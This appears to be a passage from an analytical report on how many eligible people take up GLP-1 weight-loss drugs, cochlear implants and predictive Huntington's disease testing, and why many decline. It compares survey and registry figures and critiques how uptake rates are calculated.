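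People also had more spare cash in those years, and Ophthalmology Management treats the period as an experiment on the effect of cost. The effect of the extra money cannot be fully separated from the effect of glasses being especially annoying, but even together they raised American volume to only about 60% of its 2001 level.

The alternatives to laser eye surgery have been improving. Ophthalmology Management notes that more comfortable contact lenses leave fewer people unable to tolerate them, and those people were once among the most motivated candidates for surgery. Glasses and contact lenses also let people who hesitate over the price of surgery, or are afraid of it, put off the decision for decades. An undecided short-sighted person of 25 can buy another pair of glasses and think again next year. By the mid-forties, surgery offers less because that person will soon need reading glasses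 anyway.

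## Weight-loss drugs

GLP-1 drugs imitate a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. They act on the parts of the brain that control hunger and fullness, and they slow the emptying of the stomach, so people want less food and feel full sooner. *Beyond efficacy* (Rabbani, El-Tanani and colleagues, 2026), a research review, reports that people in the main obesity trials lost about 15% of their weight on semaglutide (sold as Wegovy for obesity and Ozempic for diabetes) and about 21% on the highest dose of tirzepatide (Zepbound and Mounjaro). People lost about 8% on liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug.

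Weight-loss drugs reduce the appetite that a dieter has to resist. They are a radical option in the sense that they change a person's desires as well as their weight. But many users take them to treat disease. Doctors first prescribed them for type 2 diabetes, and some are now approved for heart disease, sleep apnoea or liver disease. In a survey by KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, 38% of Americans who had ever taken one said they did so mainly to treat a chronic condition, 30% said mainly to lose weight, and 32% said both.

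### How fast use grew

The FDA approved Wegovy, a GLP-1 drug, in 2021. Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) describes a survey of 5,065 American adults in May and June 2026. It found that 11% of adults, or about 30 million people, were taking a GLP-1 drug for weight loss, up from 3% in 2024. About 15% had taken one at some point, up from about 6%. Laser eye surgery took about 25 years to reach a similar share of its candidates, who were only part of the population.

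Gallup reports both the share of people currently using the drugs and the share who have ever used them, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Obesity Rate Declining in U.S.*, Witters and James describe their 2025 figure of 12.4% as current use, which would mean that use fell to 11% the following year. But they compare it with 5.8% in February 2024, which matches the share who had ever used the drugs, not the 3% who were using them then. If the 12.4% also counts everyone who had ever used them, that share rose from 5.8% to 12.4% and then to 15%.

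KFF's poll of 1,350 adults in late October and early November 2025 found that 12% were taking a GLP-1 drug for any purpose and 18% had ever taken one. The 18% is higher than Gallup's figures for lifetime use mostly because it includes people who took the drugs only for a disease. Excluding people who took them mainly for a chronic condition leaves about 11% of adults who had used one at least partly to lose weight, which is close to Gallup's 12.4% for the same year.

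The figures for current use are harder to reconcile. Gallup found that 11% of adults were taking the drugs for weight loss, while KFF found that only 12% were taking them for any purpose, including diabetes. If current users had the same mix of motives as everyone who had ever used the drugs, only 7% or 8% of adults in KFF's poll were taking them for weight loss. Gallup's poll came seven months later, when use had probably grown, and KFF's margin of error is three percentage points. Gallup also asks about "weight loss medications such as" Ozempic without asking why the person takes them, so some people who take them for diabetes may say yes. Most apparently do not, since in 2025 only 14% of people with diabetes told Gallup they used the drugs for weight loss, while 57% told KFF they had used them for some purpose.

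Uptake is higher among the people the drugs are meant for. The FDA approved Wegovy for adults who are obese, or who are overweight and have a related illness. KFF found that among adults whose doctor had told them in the past five years that they were overweight or obese, 23% were taking a GLP-1 drug and 34% had ever taken one. Dividing the number of users by the number of obese adults would exaggerate uptake, because users who lose enough weight are no longer counted as obese but are still counted as users. Gallup found that the obesity rate fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 36.8% in 2026.

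### What people said in 2023

In July 2023, when few Americans had tried the new drugs, KFF (2023) asked 1,327 adults whether they would be interested in a prescription weight-loss drug, and then whether they would still be interested under various conditions.

| What respondents imagined | Share interested |
|---|---|
| The drug is safe and effective | 45% |
| It comes as a pill | 44% |
| They have to inject it themselves every week | 23% |
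| Their insurance does not cover it | 16% |
| The FDA has approved it for another use, but not for weight loss | 16% |
| They may regain weight after stopping | 14% |

The strongest drugs then on sale were weekly injections, many insurers did not cover them, and trial participants regained most of their lost weight after stopping semaglutide. So the 45% were interested in something better than they could get. At the time, only 4% of adults were taking any prescription drug to lose weight, including older kinds.

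By mid-2026, the share of people who had ever used a GLP-1 drug for weight loss was one-third the size of the 45% who had expressed interest, and close to the shares KFF found when it mentioned a drawback. The match with the more detailed questions is partly luck, so it is weak evidence that they forecast use well. KFF raised the drawbacks one at a time, while a real patient in 2023 could face several together, so interest in the actual product should have been below 14%. Use has already passed that level and was still rising at Gallup's last count. The product has also improved since the poll. The polls questioned different people, so they cannot show how many of those who said yes later took the drug.

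The fear of regaining weight may have mattered less in practice than in the poll. Ashley Kirzinger, a KFF pollster, suggested to KFF Health News that people wanted to lose a few pounds without being on a drug for life. Unlike survey respondents, who have to judge the whole prospect at once, patients can start with a month's supply and decide later whether to continue.

In KFF's 2025 poll, 22% of adults not taking the drugs were interested in using one to lose weight, though only 7% were very interested. Interest was 43% among non-users with a recent diagnosis of overweight or obesity. The interested non-users made up about 19% of all adults, which together with the 12% already taking the drugs makes 31%, well below the 45% in 2023. Much of the difference is probably because some people had tried the drugs and stopped in the meantime, and because the later question was about drugs with a known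 price and known side effects.

Other polls also suggest that most people who have not tried the drugs are not eager to start. A March survey by Axios and the pollster Ipsos found that 15% of this group were interested in an injection and 21% in a pill (Axios, 2026). In August, YouGov (2026) told respondents how semaglutide works and listed its side effects, then found that 28% were interested and 48% were not at all interested. YouGov's figure for interest should be somewhat higher than Axios's because its respondents included the 10% who had already taken semaglutide for weight loss.

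Public approval of weight-loss drugs depends on the user's health. Witters and James cite a Pew survey in which 53% of Americans called the drugs a good option for people with obesity or a weight-related illness, while 62% said they were not a good option for people without such a condition. As with cosmetic surgery, some people go ahead despite this disapproval, but KFF's poll suggests that they are a small share of users. Only 15% of users had no diagnosis of diabetes, heart disease or excess weight, and some of those may have had another condition that the drugs treat.

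### Stopping and starting again

Most early users stopped taking the drugs within two years. *Discontinuation and Reinitiation of Dual-Labeled GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Among US Adults* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 125,474 overweight or obese patients who started between 2018 and 2023. The study counted patients as having stopped after 60 days without any GLP-1 drug on hand, so switching brands did not count. Within a year, 64.8% of patients without diabetes had stopped, compared with 46.5% of those with it. After two years, the figures were 84.4% and 64.1%.

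About 62% of the patients without diabetes had started on a brand approved only for diabetes. In KFF's 2023 poll, interest fell to 16% of adults when they were asked about a drug not approved for weight loss. The two findings are compatible because 16% of adults is far more people than were taking the drugs then, and the lack of approval did not hold back those who were keenest.

Many patients stopped taking the drug before they had lost much weight. Rodriguez and colleagues had weight records for about half of those who stopped. In that group, the median weight loss was 2.9%, and half had taken the drug for less than six months. Patients who were losing more weight were less likely to stop, while those with serious stomach or bowel problems were more likely to. Among patients with diabetes, those earning more than $80,000 stopped at a rate 28% lower than those earning $30,000 or less.

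Cost was the main reason patients stopped in a smaller study of individual patients' records. Cleveland Clinic's *Cost, Side Effects Top Reasons for Quitting GLP-1s for Obesity* describes 288 patients without diabetes who stopped within a year. Nearly 48% stopped because of cost or insurance, 15% because of side effects and 12% because of shortages. Fewer than 2% stopped because of disappointing weight loss. In KFF's 2025 poll, cost and side effects were about equally common reasons, but the poll included people with diabetes, whose insurance is more likely to cover the drugs.

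Price cannot be the only reason people stop taking these drugs. People who take medicine for diabetes in Britain get their prescriptions free, but *Real‐world persistence and dose titration of GLP‐1 receptor agonists*, a study of British patients with type 2 diabetes, found that 41% stopped within a year. That is not far below the American figure for patients with diabetes.

Many patients who stop taking a GLP-1 drug later resume treatment. In the study by Rodriguez and colleagues, 36% of patients without diabetes who stopped were back on a GLP-1 drug within a year, and patients who had regained weight were more likely to return. Cleveland Clinic's *What happens when patients stop taking GLP-1 drugs* (2026) found that 27% of those who stopped switched to a different medicine within a year and 20% restarted the original one.

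People who started weight-loss drugs more recently are staying on them longer. Prime Therapeutics, a company that manages drug benefits for insurers, followed 23,025 insured adults without diabetes who started Wegovy or Zepbound. Of those who began in 2021, 33% were still taking a GLP-1 drug a year later, compared with 63% of those who began in early 2024. In a second Prime Therapeutics analysis, covering the first half of 2024, the figure was 61% among patients treated for obesity. The company thinks the most likely reason for the increase is the end of shortages, which lasted from 2022 to early 2025.

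These percentages partly overstate how many people stopped, because the company counted those who began paying cash or switched to a version its records did not cover. They also partly understate it, because the company left out anyone who lost their insurance during the year. Even so, the change within the same company's data is large enough to suggest that the figure of two-thirds stopping within a year is now out of date for well-insured patients.

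Polls show a similar change. A KFF poll in May 2024 found that 12% of adults had ever used a GLP-1 drug and 6% were currently using one, or half of those who had ever tried one. By late 2025, that share had risen to two-thirds. This could be because people were staying on the drugs longer, or because many new users had not yet had time to stop.

### Prices, prescribers and pills

Much of the growth came before the big price cuts. List prices were about $1,000 a month when KFF finished its poll on 2 November 2025, but current use had doubled in 18 months. Supplies had recovered by then, and insurance covered at least part of the cost for 70% of users. Some people were also using cheaper versions mixed by pharmacies, known as compounded drugs, which the FDA does not vet. These made up 18% of current use in Gallup's 2026 survey. Over a third of the people taking them had switched from a brand-name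 drug, and 53% of people who made that switch gave cost or insurance as the main reason.

Brand-name prices then fell for people paying out of pocket. Novo Nordisk, the maker of Wegovy, cut the drug's standard cash price to $349 a month in November 2025 and offered new patients the first two doses at $199 a month, according to its *Commercial execution*. In February 2026 the US government opened TrumpRx, a website that offers discounts on drugs bought without insurance. KFF's *Public Opinion on Prescription Drugs and Their Prices* (2026) found that 16% of people who had ever taken a GLP-1 drug had visited the site within about a month of its opening.

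Insurance coverage narrowed for some people and widened for others. KFF reports that some employers restricted or dropped coverage for weight loss in 2026. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, does not normally cover drugs for weight loss alone. This may help explain why only 9% of people aged 65 and over were taking a GLP-1 drug in 2025, compared with 22% of those aged 50 to 64. HealthDay's *Use hits record high as Medicare opens access to weight loss drugs* (2026) reports that a temporary programme began offering some of the drugs to eligible Medicare members for $50 a month on 1 July. The programme started after Gallup's survey, so it did not affect the 11% figure.

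Lower prices probably do more to help people who already want the drugs than to create new demand. In the Axios poll, only 16% of uninterested people gave expense as a reason, while 51% preferred diet and exercise and 38% worried about side effects. But 56% of users in KFF's 2025 poll said the drugs were hard to afford, and nearly half of Cleveland Clinic's patients had stopped because of cost.

Online prescribing made it easier to start the drugs without waiting for a family doctor to suggest them. In YouGov's poll, 81% of Americans said no health professional had ever suggested a weight-loss drug to them. Among users surveyed by KFF, 17% had got the drugs from an online provider or website and 9% from a medical spa or cosmetic clinic, but most had gone to their own doctor or a specialist. Users may also lead people they know to start, as in Bass's model of adoption, since 37% of adults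 had a close friend or relative on the drugs.

Novo Nordisk launched a pill version of Wegovy in January 2026. Fierce Pharma's *ADA* reported in June that the pill had reached 3 million prescriptions, but this count includes refills, so the number of patients is smaller. *More than a third of patients on Wegovy pill* (Respaut, 2026) describes data showing that 36% of early users had never taken a GLP-1 drug before. The pill was therefore bringing in new people, though most early users had already tried a similar drug.

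Sales of the Wegovy pill kept climbing, reaching about $811 million in the third quarter according to Jensen (2026) in *Novo gets much-needed lift as Wegovy pill tops Wall Street forecasts*. B.T.'s *Wegovy-pillen har overpræsteret for Novo* (2026) reports that this matched sales for the whole first half of the year. Kansteiner (2026), in *The Oral GLP-1 Tracker*, describes a wider shift towards pills, with Eli Lilly's Foundayo competing against Wegovy. Still, Novo Nordisk expected its total sales to grow by no more than 2% in 2026. Sales are an imperfect measure of uptake, because price cuts and competition can lower a company's revenue even if just as many people take the drugs, and patients who switch from injections to pills add to pill sales but are not new users.

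## Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant gives a sense of sound to people whose inner ears are too damaged for hearing aids to help much. A microphone and processor outside the head pick up sound and turn it into a coded signal, which passes through the skin to a receiver under the scalp. The receiver sends electrical pulses to a thin string of electrodes inside the cochlea, the spiral organ of hearing, and the electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve directly.

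The implant does not restore normal hearing. A couple of dozen electrodes do the work of thousands of cells, so the sound is coarse. Many users can follow a conversation in a quiet room but struggle with background noise and music. Users are deaf again whenever they take the processor off, and the surgery can destroy any natural hearing left in that ear. Recipients must return to the clinic to have the device adjusted, and some need training to make sense of what they hear.

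Few adults stop using cochlear implants once they have them. *Cochlear implantation outcomes in adults*, a review, found 30 non-users among 992 recipients, or 3%. As with laser eye surgery, that figure covers only people who wanted the operation and whom a clinic judged suitable.

The rules on who qualifies differ between countries and have loosened over time. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets the rules for the National Health Service (NHS). Since 2019 it has recommended implants for adults who cannot hear sounds quieter than 80 decibels at two or more test pitches in both ears and who do badly on a speech test. The previous threshold was 90 decibels. In the United States, the FDA began allowing implants in 2019 for some children who are deaf in only one ear, and in 2025 it lowered the minimum age for profoundly deaf babies to seven months.

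### Uptake among adults

Eikelboom, Sucher and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Cochlear Implantation in Australia* that about 10.5% of potentially eligible adults in Australia have had an implant. They started with hospital records of every implant operation from July 2000 to June 2023, subtracted an estimate of replacements, and divided by 1.2 to allow for people with two implants, which left 16,417 adult recipients. No register lists the adults who could use an implant, so they estimated that number from the prevalence of severe or worse hearing loss at each age. The result implies about 156,000 eligible adults.

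This method divides the number of people who received implants over 23 years by the number eligible at one moment. Tassicker and colleagues found the same mismatch in research on Huntington's disease. The total includes recipients who have since died, which makes uptake look too high, although the paper describes this as a reason to think its figure is too low. The adult total also leaves out people who got an implant before 2000, or who got one as a child and have since grown up, which does make the figure too low. The researchers all have ties to an institute that provides implants and has received research money from manufacturers.

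*Barriers to Cochlear Implant Uptake in Adults* (Neukam, Kunnath and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 2% to 13% for uptake in the United States. The top of the range comes from strict eligibility rules. The American Academy of Audiology's *AAA and AAO CI Expansion Letter* (2022) reports that 12.7% of adults who met the traditional criteria had an implant. Those criteria require severe-to-profound hearing loss in both ears (worse than 70 decibels) and recognition of fewer than half of test sentences in the ear to be treated, even with hearing aids. Looser criteria give lower percentages, as they do for weight-loss surgery.

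The choice of denominator can also make uptake look much higher. *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake Across Ten Years* (D'Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues, 2026) put uptake in Australia at 25% in 2019, but it counted only people with profound or complete hearing loss as eligible and combined adults with children. Its numerator also looks wrong, because the 22,319 recipients it gives up to June 2019 is exactly the total that Eikelboom and colleagues reached for June 2023. D'Haese works for MED-EL, an implant manufacturer, though a company that wants to show unmet need would have little reason to exaggerate uptake.

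*Cochlear Implant Access in Six Developed Countries* (Sorkin and Buchman, 2016) cites estimates that 70% of adults with severe hearing loss and 90% of those with profound loss use hearing aids. Most potential implant recipients are therefore already treating their hearing loss and have probably seen a hearing specialist.

### Uptake among young children

Uptake among young children is close to complete in some of the same countries. Sorkin and Buchman collected estimates from specialists in six countries who met at a conference in 2014. In Australia, an estimated 98% of eligible children up to the age of two received implants in 2013. Specialists from Sweden and Britain put uptake among children at 90% or more. *Access to cochlear implantation* (Sorkin, 2013) gives 93% for Flanders, in Belgium. Sorkin worked for the American Cochlear Implant Alliance, which campaigns for wider access. Like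 the adult figures, these depend on uncertain estimates of how many children are deaf.

Parents in these countries do not have to seek out the implant, because hospitals test almost every baby's hearing in the first month of life. In Australia, an adviser contacts the family if a baby fails the test. Cost is seldom an obstacle either. In Britain, everyone who meets the criteria is entitled to treatment on the NHS (Raine, 2013, *Cochlear implants in the United Kingdom*).

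Screening and funding do not always lead to high uptake. The United States and Germany also test at least 90% of babies, and most insurance covers implants, yet Sorkin and Buchman report that uptake among children is only about 50% in the United States and 65% in Germany. They blame the advice that parents receive. In Colorado, where advisers consistently give families full information, 86% of profoundly deaf children had an implant by the age of seven. Across 12 states that shared data, the figure was 59%, though it may not cover the same ages.

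High uptake among babies takes decades to reach the rest of the population. In Australia, uptake was only 18% among eligible children aged three and over. Sorkin and Buchman attribute this to weaker referral and limited public funding, but some of them were also born before screening was widespread. If nearly all eligible babies continue to get implants, uptake will rise among older children and then young adults, even if no adult becomes more willing to have surgery.

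### Declined or never offered

Low uptake among adults could mean that adults turn implants down or that nobody offers them. *Socioeconomic and ethnic disparities associated with access to cochlear implantation* (Swords, Ghedia and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on this. It uses records from 36 British hospitals on adults whose hearing tests in the second half of 2021 met the NICE threshold. Of these 6,482 adults, 311 already had an implant. The table breaks down the other 6,171, on the assumption that staff had recorded a discussion with everyone they referred.

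| What the hospital records show | Adults | Share of the 6,171 |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion of implants | 3,967 | 64.3% |
| A discussion but no referral | 1,658 | 26.9% |
| A referral for assessment | 546 | 8.8% |

The paper gives the referral rate as 9.7%, but 546 out of 6,171 is 8.8%, though the error does not change the conclusion. Of the 5,625 people staff did not refer, about 71% had no recorded discussion of implants, so there is no sign that they had the chance to refuse. At most 1,658 people declined after a recorded discussion, and the true figure is probably lower because some of those 1,658 will have been unsuitable for implants.

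The study also overstates how many people qualified. British hospitals do not routinely give the speech test in the NICE criteria, so the researchers could apply only the hearing threshold. Some staff may also have discussed implants with patients without recording it.

A patient's chance of referral depended heavily on the hospital. Hospitals that carried out implant assessments themselves referred 19.4% of their patients, while the others referred 4.2%. Patients at the assessing hospitals may have had worse hearing or lived closer, but differences in patients' preferences are unlikely to explain a more than fourfold gap.

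However, more discussion did not reliably lead to more referrals. Some hospitals had a "cochlear implant champion", a clinician who trains colleagues and promotes awareness. These hospitals recorded discussions with 37.5% of patients and referred 8.4%, compared with 29.8% and 10.2% at other hospitals. Presumably many of the extra patients who heard about implants did not want one or were unsuitable, so it would be a mistake to count everyone without a recorded discussion as a missed user. On the other hand, Sorkin and Buchman describe a clinic in Yorkshire that taught local audiologists which patients qualify, after which adult referrals doubled.

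NICE predicted that lowering the threshold in 2019 would increase the number of adult implants by 70%. By 2024–25 the number had risen by only about 6%, according to North, Swords and colleagues (2026) in *Cochlear Implant Referrals in Adults With Severe-to-Profound Hearing Loss*. They are repeating the British study with records of 15,060 patients from 83 sites, and this time they will count patients who declined separately from those who were unsuitable and those with no recorded discussion. They expect to publish the results in early 2027.

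American records show a similar bottleneck. *Access and Attrition Across Audiology and Cochlear Implant Care Among Older Adults* (Patel, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) followed people aged 65 and over with hearing loss in both ears. Of the 746,118 who had a hearing evaluation, only 1.33% went on to an implant assessment, but 63.6% of all those assessed for an implant had the surgery.

Most of the people tested would not have qualified, and the database did not record how severe their hearing loss was. But Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.7% of all Americans in this age group meet the current, broader criteria. If the share was no higher among people with diagnosed hearing loss, about 27,600 of those tested would have qualified, nearly three times the 9,944 who were assessed.

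### Awareness and reasons for refusing

Many people know little about implants. Neukam and colleagues cite a survey of 15,138 American adults in which only 12% were aware of the technology. They also cite research showing that many people wrongly believe the whole device is inside the head. Part of that evidence comes from a survey in five European countries led by D'Haese, who works for a manufacturer. But *Age-Related Hearing Loss*, a survey of adults in Saudi Arabia with no obvious commercial link, found the same misunderstanding, with 43.6% agreeing that implants cannot be seen from the outside.

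Awareness was much higher in the Saudi survey, where 76.3% recognised that implants and hearing aids are different. This question was easier than asking people whether they have heard of implants, because it named both devices. Saudi Arabia provides implants free, yet uptake among adults there is very low, so knowing about implants and being able to afford them are evidently not enough.

People who do know about implants most often worry about the operation. Neukam and colleagues found that recipients' main concerns had included surgery, sound quality, losing their remaining hearing and being unable to reverse the decision. Clinicians interviewed for *Exploring the recruitment, ethical considerations, conduct and information dissemination*, a study in preparation for a British trial, gave similar reasons for patients' refusals, and added that some patients think they are too old or that their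 hearing aids are good enough. A hearing aid, like glasses, lets unsure patients put off surgery for years, even if it no longer works well.

Some people choose an implant and then do not get one. *The Role of Patient Motivation in Single-Sided Deafness* describes 122 patients who were deaf in one ear and discussed their options in a remote appointment. Of the 47 who chose an implant, 27 (57%) had the surgery. Among all the patients who did not get an implant, the most common reason was wanting to avoid surgery (about 32%), while insurance accounted for about 11%. These patients still had one good ear, so they had less to gain than most candidates.

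### Choosing for a child and for oneself

Parents accept implants for their children more often than adults accept them for themselves, even when a clinic has already found the patient suitable. *Determinants of Cochlear Implant Evaluation Completion and Uptake in Children* (Park, Culbertson and colleagues, 2026) covers 719 children whom doctors or audiologists had referred to a centre in North Carolina. The families of 112 did not complete the assessment. Of the 607 children who qualified, 498 (82%) had the surgery. The abstract gives 69%, which is the share of all 719 children.

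For adults, the closest comparison is *The effect of hearing loss configuration on cochlear implantation uptake rates*, a study of 619 candidates in Western Australia by Sucher, Eikelboom and colleagues.

| Type of hearing loss | Parents choosing for a child (North Carolina) | Adults choosing for themselves (Western Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar loss in both ears | 89% | 62% |
| Deaf in one ear only | 74% | 22% |

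The children's figure in the first row covers severe-to-profound hearing loss, while the adult figure covers any similar loss in both ears that led to an assessment. The two places also have different health systems, and the North Carolina centre has higher uptake than the national average. The gap is still large, especially for people with one good ear, whose need for an implant is least obvious.

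This difference at the final step explains only part of the gap in overall uptake. In Australia, uptake among the youngest children is about nine times the adult rate. If every parent and 62% of adults said yes when a clinic offered the implant, that alone would make children's uptake about 1.6 times the adult rate. The remaining factor of nearly six would have to arise before the clinic makes an offer. Some of that earlier gap also reflects choice, because an adult who dislikes the idea can refuse a referral or never ask for one.

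Parents of a deaf baby have reasons to decide differently from an adult who lost their hearing late in life. The adult already has a language and may have found ways to manage. The parents are deciding whether their child will have a good chance of learning to speak, and they have only a few years to decide. They also do not undergo the operation themselves. Like parents choosing between embryos, they are deciding for someone who cannot take part in the decision.

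In North Carolina, children who got implants were 4.9 years old on average when they were referred, while those who qualified but did not get one were 8.4. Older children can object to surgery, and their families may have adapted to their hearing loss, but the records do not show who made the decision. Most children are far too young to have a say. Nassiri, Marinelli and colleagues found in *Age and Incidence of Cochlear Implantation in the Pediatric Population* that American children who received implants before the age of three typically did so at 16 months.

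### The objection from Deaf communities

Many Deaf people (capitalized to mean those who share a sign language and a culture) object to giving implants to children too young to consent. They see a deaf child as a potential member of a linguistic minority, not a patient who needs a cure. In their view, surgeons are operating on healthy children to make them more like the hearing majority. Most deaf children have hearing parents, who may never have met a deaf adult and who get much of their advice from clinicians who provide implants.

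Another part of the objection is about language and does not depend on valuing Deaf culture. Implants work better for some children than for others, and nobody can reliably predict how well a particular baby will do. If the family relies on speech alone and the implant works poorly, the child may reach school age without being fluent in any language. A deaf baby can learn a sign language from birth, without surgery, if the people around the child use it.

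Widespread use of implants also affects families who refuse them. As fewer children learn to sign, schools for deaf children lose pupils and a signing child has fewer friends to talk to. Refusing therefore becomes harder as more families accept implants, even though each family's choice may be voluntary.

In 1991 the National Association of the Deaf, an American civil rights organisation, condemned the FDA's approval of implants for children. In 2000 it recognised implants as one option among several and respected parents' right to choose them, but it still rejected the idea that deafness is something to cure and continued to support sign language.

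Supporters of early implants reply that waiting until a child can consent is also a decision with permanent effects. The brain learns spoken language most easily in the first few years of life, so a person born deaf who gets an implant at 18 will probably benefit much less than one who gets it as a baby. The review of adult outcomes offers some support for this. More than half of the 30 non-users had been deaf since before they learned to speak, although most adults who get implants lost their hearing later in life.

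This is a good answer to the proposal to wait, but it does not justify keeping sign language from a child who has an implant. Early access to language matters on both sides of the argument, and a child can learn to sign while learning to use the device. Signing also gives the child a language to rely on if the implant fails or works poorly. Neukam and colleagues report that the political dispute has eased. They cite the policy of using American Sign Language alongside English that Gallaudet University, a university for deaf students in Washington, adopted in 2019.

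It is unclear how much the objection has reduced uptake. Sorkin and Buchman argue that negative and inaccurate information from the Deaf community discourages American doctors from mentioning implants and leads some parents to wait too long, but they advocate for implants and do not estimate the effect. They also say that this was not a major issue in the other five countries. Uptake among children in Germany was still well below the British and Swedish rates, so poor advice can evidently hold down uptake without organised opposition.

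Park and colleagues found that in North Carolina, whether a child used speech, sign or both had no statistically significant effect on whether the family accepted an implant. Those families had already agreed to a referral or at least received one, so the result does not cover parents who rejected the idea from the start. The analysis also did not include the parents' hearing, so it cannot show how often Deaf parents choose implants or whether that has changed since 1991.

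## Genetic tests for future disease

A predictive genetic test shows whether a healthy person carries a gene variant that causes a disease or raises the risk of one. Taking the test involves little more than giving a blood or saliva sample. But people can't unlearn the result, and it may also reveal something about their parents, siblings and children.

Of the genetic tests for future disease, the one for Huntington's disease has the longest record of what people said about testing and what they did. The disease destroys nerve cells in the brain, which gradually affects movement, thinking and mood. According to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington’s Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019), symptoms usually begin between ages 30 and 50 and worsen over 10 to 25 years until death. Doctors can treat some symptoms, but no approved drug slows the disease.

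### Before there was a test

Everyone has two copies of the gene involved in Huntington's, one from each parent. A person with the disease usually has one faulty copy and one normal one, and passes on one at random, so each child has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty copy. Children who inherit the normal copy will not develop the disease and cannot pass it on.

Huntington's disease is caused by a short piece of DNA that repeats too many times, and the test counts the repeats. People with 40 or more will develop the disease if they live long enough, people with 36 to 39 may or may not, and people with fewer will not. The test does not show when symptoms will start.

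Laboratories first offered a predictive test in 1986. This indirect test compared DNA from several family members. Researchers identified the gene in 1993, and a direct test soon followed that needed a sample only from the person at risk.

Before testing began, researchers in the United States and Europe asked people at risk whether they would want it. Each survey had fewer than 200 respondents, some only a few dozen, and the share who said they would take a test ranged from about 55% to 80%. These answers express only willingness, though later papers often call them intentions. Many respondents were already in touch with clinics or patients' associations, so they may have been keener on testing than other people at risk.

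Doctors also expected demand to be high. Karen Anderson, a psychiatrist at Georgetown University Medical Center, recalled that they thought many people would want the test simply to end the uncertainty.

### How many took it

The best estimate of uptake comes from Britain, where all 23 testing centres sent anonymous records to one database. Baig and colleagues counted 9,407 predictive tests from 1993 to 2014. To calculate uptake, they excluded tests from 1993, when the direct test was available for only part of the year, and tests of people who were under 18 or whose inherited risk was not 50%. After they estimated figures for the 5% of yearly reports that were missing, the total was about 8,382 tests. A diagram in the paper gives 8,442, but the difference barely affects the result.

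In the corrected formula, T is this number of tests and D stands for P + N, everyone eligible during the period:

uptake = T ÷ D × 100 = 8,382 ÷ 48,200 × 100 = 17.4%

To estimate D, the researchers assumed that 12.3 in every 100,000 adults have Huntington's, that there are 4.2 people at 50% risk for each patient, and that patients live for 18.8 years after symptoms begin. A simplified version of the calculation, with a constant adult population of 45 million, shows how D gets so large:

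- Patients at any one time: 45 million × 12.3 ÷ 100,000 = about 5,500
- People at risk at the start: 5,500 × 4.2 = about 23,000
- New patients each year: 5,500 ÷ 18.8 = about 290
- People who become eligible over 21 years: 290 × 4.2 × 21 = about 26,000

The total is about 49,000 people, close to the published estimate. More than half of them became eligible after the period began, when a relative developed the disease. Dividing all the tests by the 23,000 people at risk at the start would give an uptake of 36%, about twice the correct figure. Tassicker and colleagues found a similar difference at their service in Victoria, Australia, where the old method gave 35% and the corrected one about 15%.

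The British estimate is less certain than its published margin of error of 16.9% to 18.0% suggests, because that range allows for chance variation in the number of tests but not for mistakes in the assumptions. If 8 in every 100,000 adults have Huntington's, the estimated uptake rises to 26.8%. If 13 do, and there are five people at risk for each patient, it falls to 13.7%. Even the highest of these figures is far below the share of people who said in the 1980s that they would take the test.

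The 17.4% is also not the share of people who will ever take the test. Half of those who took it were 37 or older, and D includes many younger people who may take it later. An average of 535 people a year took the test from 1994 to 1998, and 362 a year after that. As with laser eye surgery, people who had been waiting seem to have rushed to take it early on. In the simplified calculation, about 1,200 people become eligible each year. If both that rate and the 362 tests a year continued, cumulative uptake would rise slowly towards 30% over many decades, about half the share who said they were willing.

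### Why published rates differ

Published rates for other places run from 5% to 44.7%. Baig and colleagues compare the methods behind them, and the table gives a selection.

| Place and period | Reported uptake | How researchers calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1993–1999 | 5% | No allowance for people who became eligible later |
| Greece, 1995–2008 | 8.6% | No allowance for people who became eligible later |
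| Victoria, Australia, 1996–2003 | 15.4% | Same formula as the British study |
| Britain, 1994–2014 | 17.4% | T ÷ D, as above |
| Netherlands, 1987–1997 | 24% | Included tests on people at 25% risk, but left those people out of the eligible population |
| Slovenia, 1997–2007 | 44.7% | Divided by people whom registries and medical records had identified as at risk |

The Slovenian figure is so high partly because some people were missing from the records. Those who avoid the subject of Huntington's may also avoid the clinics that would record them. The count also included tests on people whose risk was below 50%, and there were only 68 tests.

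The low French figure of 5% is harder to explain by differences in method, because allowing for newly eligible people would lower it further. The study covered only the first few years of direct testing, so tests had less time to accumulate, but real differences in demand or access may also have contributed. Studies that used the corrected formula agree fairly well, since Northern Ireland's rate of 12% to 15% is also close to Victoria's.

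Some people went without the test because they didn't know that a relative had Huntington's. This can't explain most of the low uptake, because Anderson's estimate for the United States covers only people who know they are at risk, and it is even lower, at 10% to 15%.

### Changing their minds at the clinic

Some people ask for the test and later withdraw, which they can do at any point. International guidelines recommend genetic counselling before a result, which gives people time to consider how they would cope with bad news and whom they would tell.

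Bernhardt and colleagues (2009) followed 478 people who came to a German centre for counselling between 1993 and 2004. When counselling began, 71% (about 339 people) wanted the test. Baig and colleagues list 248 completed tests for the centre, which is 52% of everyone who came. If all 248 people had wanted the test at the start, about 27% of the 339 did not get a result. Some may have been between appointments when the study ended, but a sizeable number evidently changed their minds.

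This 52% is the share of people who take the Huntington's test after already taking a serious step towards it. Uptake among everyone at risk is lower, because most never make an appointment. The gap between 52% and 17.4% suggests that most people who go untested never start counselling.

### Why people decline

Between 1999 and 2008, researchers on the Prospective Huntington At-Risk Observational Study (PHAROS) followed 1,001 Americans who were at risk of Huntington's disease and had chosen not to learn whether they carried the mutation. The participants let the researchers test their DNA on the understanding that nobody would tell them the result. The researchers also asked them why they did not want to know.

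Pena's *Genetic Testing for Huntington's Declined Due to Lack of Effective Treatments* reports the answers of 733 of them. The lack of an effective cure or treatment was a major reason for 66%, and so was being unable to undo the knowledge. Practical obstacles mattered much less, since 61% were not concerned about the length of the testing process and 59% were not concerned about the burden of taking part.

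The people in PHAROS had agreed to years of research visits, so they could probably reach clinics more easily than most people at risk. The study may therefore understate how much travel and lost work deter people from testing. It still gives better evidence of real refusal than the records on adult cochlear implants, which show no discussion of the option for most eligible patients.

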